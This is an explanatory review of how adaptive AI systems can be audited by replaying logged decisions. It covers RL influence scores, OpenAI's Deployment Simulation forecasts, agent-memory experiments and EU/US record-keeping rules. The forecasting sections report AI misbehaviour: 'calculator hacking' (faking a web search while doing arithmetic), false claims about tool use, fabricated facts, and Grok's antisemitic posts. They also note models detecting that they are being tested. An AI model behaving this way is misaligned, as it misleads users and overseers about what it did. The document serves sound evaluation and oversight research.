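Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, have mostly avoided the problem by looking at short periods. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a standard method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, PPO collects a batch of experience with the current decision rule, updates the rule on that batch several times, and then discards the batch. Fixed-log replay and recollection are the same within a single round because the batch doesn't change.

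Hu and colleagues used gradient tracing to score each record by its effect on either the probability of a particular action or a stand-in for total reward. They left out each record's effect on later data because sampling is random and has no gradient of its own, but warned that the resulting errors could grow exponentially over many rounds.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the records with negative scores from one round, retrained from the same starting point and compared the rewards. They did this separately for each round in tasks that included navigating a grid and driving on a motorway. Removing these records usually improved the result, while removing a similar number at random usually made it worse. In the driving task, though, the method failed in a round where ordinary training was also going badly. The scores are measured against the current batch, so they become unreliable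 when that batch is misleading.

The scores also helped to explain why some records did harm. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the system must reach a goal without falling into holes, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. An advantage estimate is the system's estimate of how much better an action was than its usual behaviour. The system gave positive estimates to some moves away from the goal and negative estimates to some moves towards it. Knowing this is more useful to an auditor than a list of harmful records, because it identifies a fault in the learning signal that developers can fix.

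When Hu and colleagues filtered every round in this way, the system needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training, depending on the task. This is good evidence that the filter improves training, but it doesn't show how any one record affected the final system, because each filtered round led to new data and the comparison covers all the removals together. Hu and colleagues also say that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

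The filter that Shu and colleagues built for language models has the same limit, because it doesn't estimate how dropping an attempt would have changed the model's later attempts.

### Following a record across rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the scores to later rounds and shows that one-round scores can be misleading even when future data doesn't change. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, some records that looked harmful over one round were helpful over several. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

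RL-IF follows a small change in one record's weight through every later update. At each update, it calculates how the change carries over from the previous version of the decision rule, which is the effect fixed-log replay captures. An optional second term estimates how the change affects the data collected in later rounds. Because a single random action has no gradient, RL-IF uses the gradient of the average over many random actions, which it estimates from the gradients of the action probabilities.

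Liu and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They trained for two consecutive rounds and chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 training samples. They retrained 32 times without each subset, collecting new data with the updated rule each time, and averaged the results. They repeated the test with three seeds. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores.

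| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient tracing | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the future-data term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the future-data term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the future-data term made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the simpler version is usually good enough, and they support this with a theorem that limits the term's relative size. The theorem assumes that the learning rate shrinks in each round after the removed record, but the paper lists a single learning rate for each task.

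This test can't establish that future data hardly matter in general. With two rounds, the altered rule has only one chance to collect different data, so the test can't detect an effect that builds up over many rounds. The overall scores are also low. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and much of the rest could come from an effect that neither version captures. Random variation between reruns probably lowers the scores too, though averaging over 32 reruns should reduce this problem.

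The future-data term is incomplete. To keep the calculation manageable, Liu and colleagues include the change in which action the system would take in a given situation, but leave out the change in which situations it would encounter. The omitted change could be important for a walking robot, because a different step leads to a different position and therefore to different later choices. The near-identical scores show that this partial correction added little, but they don't measure the full effect of recollection.

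A more direct test would retrain twice after each deletion, once on the recorded later data and once on newly collected data. The difference between the results would be the effect of future data, measured without an approximate formula.

Liu and colleagues also found that the future-data term seemed to help in FrozenLake. They compared the scores with the measured effects of removing individual records, again over two rounds with newly collected data. The correlation was 0.69 with the term, 0.46 without it and 0.54 for gradient tracing. The standard errors of the last two are about 0.16, so the advantage could be partly chance, but its direction is what Rege's theory would predict. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 0.005, 50 times the rate used for the two robots.

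To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues calculated a ratio that increases with the learning rate and the sensitivity of the action probabilities, and decreases with the curvature of the training loss. It was about 18,000 times as high in FrozenLake as in Ant. A high ratio is a plausible warning sign for auditors, but three tasks are too few to establish at what value the future-data effect becomes important.

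Their training method provides some indirect evidence about longer periods. It runs several rounds, scores all the records, removes the worst ones and retrains on the rest by fixed-log replay. On average, it needed 42.8 per cent less new experience than ordinary training to reach the same performance. The benefit levelled off when the period reached about five rounds, and the longest periods sometimes gave slightly worse results. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of limit to a growing mismatch between the recorded data and the retrained rule. Other causes are possible, but an auditor who wants to replay hundreds of rounds should expect the same difficulty.

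The theory and the experiments are therefore compatible. Rege shows that fixed-log replay can fail badly when a learner takes large steps or influences its data in unknown ways. Liu and colleagues found little sign of such a failure over two rounds in robots that learn in small steps. Neither paper tests a system that learns from people, whose reactions may change over weeks or months.

### Checking whether later data could change the answer

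An auditor can often find out whether the gap matters before attempting recollection. If the learner influences its data only through known action probabilities, later data can change the average replay result by at most

(sum of the differences in action probability) × (range of possible final results)

The auditor calculates the sum for a choice between two actions by replaying the altered learner through the log and comparing its probability with the logged probability at each later decision.

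In the two-round example, the difference is 0.026 and the final p could be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the allowance is about 0.026. The average replay effect is only 0.001, so the auditor would know not to trust its direction. With a second learning rate of 0.05, the altered learner's final p can only be between about 0.45 and 0.50. This reduces the allowance to 0.0013, so the auditor can trust the direction of the −0.025 replay effect.

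Suppose that, in a replay of HeartSteps, deleting Tuesday's update lowers the chance of a prompt two days later by 0.03, and that the altered probabilities differ from the logged ones by 0.002 on average over the ten decisions in between. The final probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.8, so the allowance for changes in the later data is 10 × 0.002 × 0.7 = 0.014. This is smaller than 0.03, so the direction of the effect is secure. Over 400 decisions with the same average difference, the allowance would be 0.56, and the replay could not establish the direction. One log also gives only a rough estimate of both the average replay effect and the summed differences, so a result close to the limit should count as undecided.

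If the allowance is too large, the auditor can simulate the later data with a fitted model and report the result next to the replay's. If the two results clearly disagree, the answer depends on how people would have responded to the altered system, and the auditor can find that out only by running a new trial.

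## Replaying the conversations and agent runs of language models

People respond to what a chatbot writes, so if a replay produces a different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense. For example, if the original model offered two options and the user answered "the second one, please", that message doesn't fit a new reply that offers only one. Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for replaying conversations, mostly avoids this problem by replaying only one reply in each conversation.

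### Forecasting how a new model will behave

OpenAI uses the method to estimate, before a model comes out, how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This is the prefix.
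2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate in the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying details. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment and false claims about using a tool.

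The team compared the forecasts with an older test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the older test for 7. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation's lead shrinks to 9 against 7 out of 10.

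A simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did no better than this overall. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use to auditors because they can't know before release which rates will change.

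| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but it predicted that fabricated facts would halve when they in fact increased. These two results nearly cancel out in the overall score. Calculator hacking counts heavily against the simulation, but even with that category excluded, predicting unchanged rates would score slightly better.

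OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The paper adds that the team filed forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors that had favoured their method. They therefore don't treat it as a confirmed prediction that their method estimated rates better than the older test in six of nine categories.

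The search for new misbehaviour has had one success, a retrospective finding that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations found nothing new. If the search detects anything that appears at least ten times, this result makes it unlikely that any new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The search cannot reliably find much rarer failures, because one that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

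A replay also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, and such signs might change its behaviour. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional evaluations.

### Why the calculator forecast was wrong

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone relying on it would have expected the behavior to almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

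An error like this can come from the environment or from the prefixes. Environment error arises when the software, settings or tools around the model differ from those of the live service. Prefix error arises when people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate them, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Any remaining difference from the real rate is then environment error, and the difference between this replay and the earlier one on GPT-5.2's conversations is prefix error. The two multiply:

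forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual)

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from the live service's. They say they have since fixed this, but they don't report a new forecast that would confirm it.

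An auditor can look for environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. For example, GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6, while its actual rate was 56.0. Increasing GPT-5.4's forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But across the nine disallowed-content categories, the same adjustment would have worsened about as many forecasts as it improved. A large mismatch is therefore more useful as a reason to repair the environment than as a correction factor.

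### What one reply leaves out

A new model that flatters people slightly more might receive more personal messages, which might lead to further flattery. Replaying a single reply can't show this. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, but it gives no figures.

The comparison of prefixes gives some indirect evidence. GPT-5.4's own conversations include people's reactions to GPT-5.4's earlier replies, and GPT-5.2's do not, so a change in those reactions would appear as prefix error. Since that error was at most a factor of about 2.5, such changes probably had a modest effect on average rates. But the measurements covered only the second and third weeks after release, too soon to detect slow changes such as growing emotional dependence on the model.

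Individual complaints are harder to audit. If someone objects to advice they received after 20 messages, an auditor can replay each of the model's replies with the recorded conversation before it. But like any fixed-log replay, this won't show whether a different second reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

Conversations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest taking prefixes from the most recent conversations.

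### Simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and their results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn of runs that originally used GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. It had four aids:

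- the original run, so that a repeated call could get the recorded result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which some commands could really run
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to online services

A third model call compared the real and simulated endings of each run and tried to pick the real one. When the simulation used all four aids, the call chose the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell the two endings apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched those in the real runs.

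These results are promising for estimating rates. They are weaker evidence that any particular response was correct, because the judge was also GPT-5.4 and assessed only whether the ending looked real. A simulated test suite might convincingly report that a program works when the real suite would have failed, which could reverse the conclusion of an audit of a single run. Access to online services also creates a risk of hindsight leakage.

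### A public test for outsiders

Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants used ChatGPT for free and agreed to the release of their conversations. Five OpenAI models each rewrote the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

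For the three models that Williams and colleagues analysed, estimates from public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays also identified the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though the conversations were older than the fault. Public data can therefore reveal a new model's problems, but the estimates are rough.

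Outsiders usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either. Without it, the average error in estimates of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times as large.

WildChat is less suitable for studying agents, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6, which covers eight categories including those six. Larger errors in the six categories are plausible, but how much larger is uncertain, since the figure of 37 may come from a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging.

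Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also from OpenAI, so its agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

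### Which part of its record an agent follows

An agent can also adapt without any retraining, through its record of earlier attempts. The first section described how ReplayLens alters such records to test small trained programs. Xu and colleagues also applied it to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in three tasks:

- **Choosing data.** The model chose one of four ways to select training data for a classifier, using 24 records of earlier choices and their scores.
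- **Planning experiments.** It started with eight recorded trials, ran three new ones and submitted one of 96 configurations.
- **Debugging.** It saw four earlier attempts to fix a program and chose from 12 possible patches.

| Change to the record | Data choices changed | Final plans changed | Plan score | Final patches changed | Patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.618 | – | 1.000 |
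| Scores swapped between actions | 81% | 88% | 0.359 | 17% | 0.875 |
| Intact records moved | 0% | 0% | 0.617 | 0% | 1.000 |
| Actions renamed throughout | 0% | About 0% | 0.619 | 0% | 1.000 |

The percentages for data choices and plans account for random variation between repeated requests. The recorded scores clearly affected the agent's actions, but the order of the records had no detectable effect. In the first task, the agent always chose the action with the highest average score, though the model may not calculate averages.

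Past experience could outweigh new evidence. In the planning task, three new experiments weren't enough for the agent to recover from the swapped scores. Given the same swapped scores, a simple search that tried three configurations at random and submitted the best result on record scored 0.443, better than the agent's 0.359. The debugging agent recovered more often. Swapped scores changed its first choice in 60 per cent of cases but its final choice in only 17 per cent.

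In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the agent a memory that kept only the last 16 records to arrive. Reloading the same events in a different order changed 57 per cent of its decisions, but its average score fell only from 0.673 to 0.668.

In the data-choice task, the researchers designed the histories so that different rules would lead to different choices. This makes it easier to tell what the agent depends on, but it doesn't show how often that dependence would matter with ordinary records. The menus were also short, so agents with more freedom might behave differently.

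### Swapping a robot's memories

An agent's memory can change its actions without making them better suited to what happened. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested this with robots in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one task, Put Back, a robot takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then all the possible trays are empty, so the robot can identify the right one only from memory.

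The researchers built pairs of histories that called for different trays but ended with identical camera images, joint positions and instructions. They ran the robot's control model, Mem-0, once with each memory and the same random seed, then checked which tray each action moved towards. A second task, Swap, involved moving two identical blocks among three trays.

| Result in simulation | Put Back | Swap |
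|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Correct choices of tray | 73% | 50% |
| Pairs correct with both memories and every seed | 20 | 0 |

In Swap, the memory slightly altered the robot's path but never its choice of tray. Each pair called for two different trays, so the robot, which chose the same tray both times, was right exactly half the time. An auditor who checked only whether the action changed would have wrongly concluded that memory guided the choice.

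Memory guided many choices in Put Back, but unreliably. The failures were concentrated at one of the four tray positions, where the robot chose correctly only 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with at least 86 per cent at each of the others. Mem-0 had completed all 20 ordinary Put Back runs in an earlier check, so its success rate did not show this problem.

Replaying only the next action can also miss an influence that appears later. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the memory partway through ordinary Put Back runs and let the robot continue. They tested two control models, each in 48 runs with its own memory restored and 48 with a memory that pointed to a different tray. With their own memories, the models succeeded in 48 and 47 runs. With the other memory, neither model ever succeeded, and the robot eventually went to the tray in the replacement memory in every run. In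 a separate set of Mem-0 runs where the memory was replaced early, the robot's first movements showed no clear preference for either tray, but it later followed the replacement memory in every run.

The evidence from a physical robot is much less clear. The robot completed the manipulation in nine of 32 Put Back attempts, and five of those nine were at the wrong tray. Changing the random seed altered its movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. The test used only eight pairs of histories, and robot operators rather than independent observers labelled the outcomes, so it provides little evidence about how memory guided those movements.

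### Correcting cheap predictions with real reruns

A long agent run can contain dozens of decisions, and rerunning every one takes a lot of compute. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. To estimate a decision's credit, or how much it contributed to the final score, their method restores the tools to their state just before the decision. It then runs both the agent's action and an alternative, and the same agent finishes each run. The difference between the two final scores is a sample of the decision's credit.

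The method predicts the credit of every decision but reruns only a random selection. It then corrects the predictions:

estimated credit = d + (S/q)(D − d)

Here d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of rerunning the decision, S is 1 if the rerun took place and 0 otherwise, and D is the score difference from the rerun. The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, with reruns in place of logged outcomes.

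For example, if the prediction is 0.2, the true credit is 1, and q is 0.25, then a decision without a rerun keeps its estimate of 0.2. One with a rerun gets 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1, which equals the true credit even though both individual estimates are far off. An auditor could use this method to judge an agent's searches as a group, but for one disputed search it would be better to rerun that decision many times.

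Meng and colleagues first tested the estimates in a small environment where they could calculate the true credit of all 2,000 decisions. The corrections reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. They then used the estimates to train question-answering agents. On two standard sets of questions, the share of correct answers with complete supporting evidence reached 56.7 and 36.8 per cent, about 4 percentage points more than with another method that had the same access to reruns. The gain built up over many updates, and in a single update the difference between methods was indistinguishable from zero.

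The credit measures whether an action improved the outcome compared with the available alternatives, not whether past experience led the agent to choose it. A separate test comes closer to answering that question by changing the passages the agent reads. In one case, the researchers removed the passage that gave a museum founder's birthplace. The agent trained with corrected credit responded that the evidence no longer gave the birthplace, while the comparison agent still named the city. Across four types of edit that changed the meaning, the first agent responded correctly 69 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent, so both often failed to follow the evidence.

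Replaying an agent's run requires an exact copy of its tools' earlier state, which auditors often can't get for live services or irreversible actions. The scores must also be reliable. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the verifier's labels, the agent's result on the harder set of questions fell from 36.8 to 30.2 per cent.

### The instructions behind Grok's offensive posts

An auditor can also remove instructions from a model's prompt, which takes much less computation than the retraining that the GPT-4o sycophancy case would have required. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, says it did this in July 2025 after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X.

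Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, and a page titled *groks instructies* reproduces it in full. According to xAI, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The company disabled Grok on X about 16 hours later. It then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three of the 11 added lines, which were instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo extremist views already in a thread.

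The explanation is plausible, but the statement doesn't report how often Grok replied offensively with and without each line, or whether any one of the three was enough to cause the fault. As with GPT-4o, the fix removed all the suspected causes at once, so Grok's later behaviour doesn't show that those three lines were responsible. Willison found that the first line had never appeared in the published prompts, so outsiders couldn't check for it there.

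Another possible cause is a change to Grok's public instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed them over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) dates the change to the Monday, the same day as the update that xAI blamed. xAI didn't mention this change in its statement.

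Engineers could easily test the two explanations together by replaying the same posts with neither change, with each one alone and with both. If offensive replies were common only with both, the accidental update would be only part of the explanation. Testing every combination of the 11 added lines would take 2,048 prompts. With 100 posts for each prompt, that would be about 205,000 replies, fewer than the number of conversations in OpenAI's study.

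After the fix, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies. This is a sensible check, but the results need to be compared with replays that use the faulty instructions. If a post had a 10 per cent chance of producing an offensive reply, a single replay would produce a harmless one 90 per cent of the time even without the fix. The threads may also contain Grok's own offensive posts and people's reactions to them, so engineers would have to begin each replay before Grok's first reply to find out whether the instructions could have started the problem.

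## What laws and regulators ask for

xAI and OpenAI decided for themselves how much of their investigations to publish. An outsider who wanted to repeat their tests would need a legal right to the records, and the companies would need to have kept them. None of the main EU and US rules on AI, online platforms, medical devices or finance expressly requires a company to keep action probabilities or random seeds. Several require records of versions and changes, but a description of an old version is not a copy that an auditor can run.

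### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so people may not be able to tell whether it treated them unfairly. The same reason could support replay audits. The law's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as scoring credit, sorting job applications or marking exams, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a robot that assists in surgery.

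The Act therefore covers a lender's credit-scoring model but not an ordinary coding assistant like Composer. It probably doesn't cover trials like HeartSteps and Oralytics either, because it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform is mostly cosmetic and delays the duties without fixing a law that demands too much of high-risk systems.

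Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under this wording, it is debatable whether learning new values every night changes a system's "design". If it doesn't, a credit-scoring model launched in November 2027 could keep learning for years without any duty under the Act to log its decisions.

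### Logs and documentation

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and oversee its daily operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

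For everything else, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must decide what to record. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, notes the lack of specific instructions and recommends giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was produced. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes typical logs as holding inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. An auditor could rerun many decisions from such a log, but couldn't use importance weights to estimate what another rule would have achieved. The paper criticizes these logs for including too little about how people and AI systems share the work, including whether human oversight took place. Auditors need that information too, because unrecorded overrides can bias their estimates.

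Providers and deployers (organisations that use the system) must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Six months is too short for many audits of lending, since a borrower may not default until the second year. It is therefore unlikely to be an appropriate period for those systems, but the Act doesn't set a longer minimum.

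Providers must keep the technical documentation for much longer, until 10 years after the system's release. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, including:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones
- the software versions and the intended hardware
- the origin and main characteristics of the training data
- signed and dated test reports, with the test logs
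- planned changes, and relevant changes made during the system's life.

An official investigating a three-year-old decision could therefore read a general description of how the system worked, but might find that nobody had kept the log of that decision. The table compares the Act's duties with what a replay needs.

| Duty or power | Action probabilities | Random seeds | Past versions |
|---|---|---|---|
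| Event logs | Only if the provider logs them | Only if the provider logs them | Perhaps a version number, but no working copy |
| Technical documentation | Not required | Not required | Descriptions only |
| Control of feedback loops | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Monitoring after sale | Only if the provider's plan includes them | Only if the provider's plan includes them | Only if the provider's plan includes them |
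| Authorities' access to data and code | Only if they exist | Only if they exist | Only if they exist |
| Retention orders from the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the order covers them and the system records them | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the company still has them |

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, went out for comment in May 2026. It has sections on storing and protecting logs, and on events that may indicate a substantial modification. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Neither was complete in June. The catalogue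 entry for the European version of the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the first duties apply.

The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that records be accurate, complete and traceable to their source, and that organisations delete them securely after an appropriate time.

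### Duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to prevent feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. A lender has this problem if its model gets no data on how refused applicants would have repaid. The article doesn't specify a test for feedback or require randomisation, so a provider could comply and still leave an auditor with no overlap between the decisions the system made and those the auditor wants to evaluate.

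Under the Act, a system normally needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that result from learning don't require a new assessment if the provider defined them at the first one and documented them. For example, a lender might declare that its model will retrain every month on repayment data and that its error rate will stay below 8 per cent for every age group. An auditor could later test each monthly version against that limit if the lender had stored the versions.

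After sale, providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The original Act provided for a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, and the Commission must publish the guidance by 2 September 2027. Providers will have more freedom to design a plan that suits a learning system, but also to leave out what a replay needs.

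The rule on serious incidents comes closest to protecting the evidence. A provider must normally report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. But this restricts only investigations, and an adaptive system also changes as it learns. A system updated every five hours would go through 72 versions in 15 days. The safest course is to save the code, learned values and stored memory as soon as anyone reports the incident.

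### What authorities can see

Article 74 gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to develop it, including remote access where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

Source code alone won't reproduce a decision, because the learned values are usually stored separately. Annex VII of the Act lets outside assessors inspect a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but providers of most listed systems carry out their own assessments. It is also debatable whether data "used for the development" of a system includes data the system gathered after release. An authority may be able to get this material through its general powers to demand information, but a clear rule would prevent disputes.

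The EU's AI Office has broader powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms. Under the EU's amending regulation, it can order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, require them to retain data, and appoint independent auditors. For instance, it could order a chatbot company to keep old system prompts and model versions if the Office needed them to assess compliance. Such an order only preserves what the company has already recorded or records from then on.

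### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Under the Commission's detailed audit rules, in force since 2024, auditors' tests can include experiments and checks on algorithms. An auditor could therefore replay a recommendation system's past decisions, but doesn't have to. The audits assess compliance with legal duties, which may not require finding out what made a system change.

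The Commission and national regulators can also demand data and explanations of how algorithms work. In January 2025, the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents on future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. Those documents would help an investigator work out when an algorithm changed, but the investigator couldn't use them to rerun it.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. The rules give A/B test results as an example of data they might request. In these tests, a company randomly assigns users to different versions and usually knows the probability of each assignment, which makes the results valuable for estimating what another decision rule would have achieved. The law doesn't require platforms to run such tests or to log the probability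 of each recommendation.

When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the amended AI Act makes these existing risk assessments and audits the first step in assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the Act afterwards.

### Medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan doesn't need a new application for each change. The FDA published its final, nonbinding guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

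The three parts of a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The second part covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release updates. This gives an auditor a clear account of what should have happened, which is more than most companies produce for a learning system. But the plan doesn't guarantee a stored copy of every version or a log of every decision.

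The FDA's guidance doesn't require the action probabilities that several methods for estimating missing outcomes depend on. This may matter little for software that reads scans, because an auditor can test a new version on old scans with known diagnoses. It matters more for a device that adjusts insulin doses, because each dose affects the patient's later blood sugar. Testing a new version on old readings would show which doses it recommends but not how those doses would have affected the patient, so an audit would need one of these methods.

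### Banks and trading firms

Banks were testing their models under formal rules long before the AI Act. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling US banks to check a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. They also called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since May 2024.

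Back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes, differs from counterfactual replay. A lender can check whether 10 per cent of its borrowers defaulted, as its model predicted, without learning anything about the applicants it refused. Another US rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. An auditor can therefore see the inputs for refusals as well as approvals, but needs the old model to rerun the decisions.

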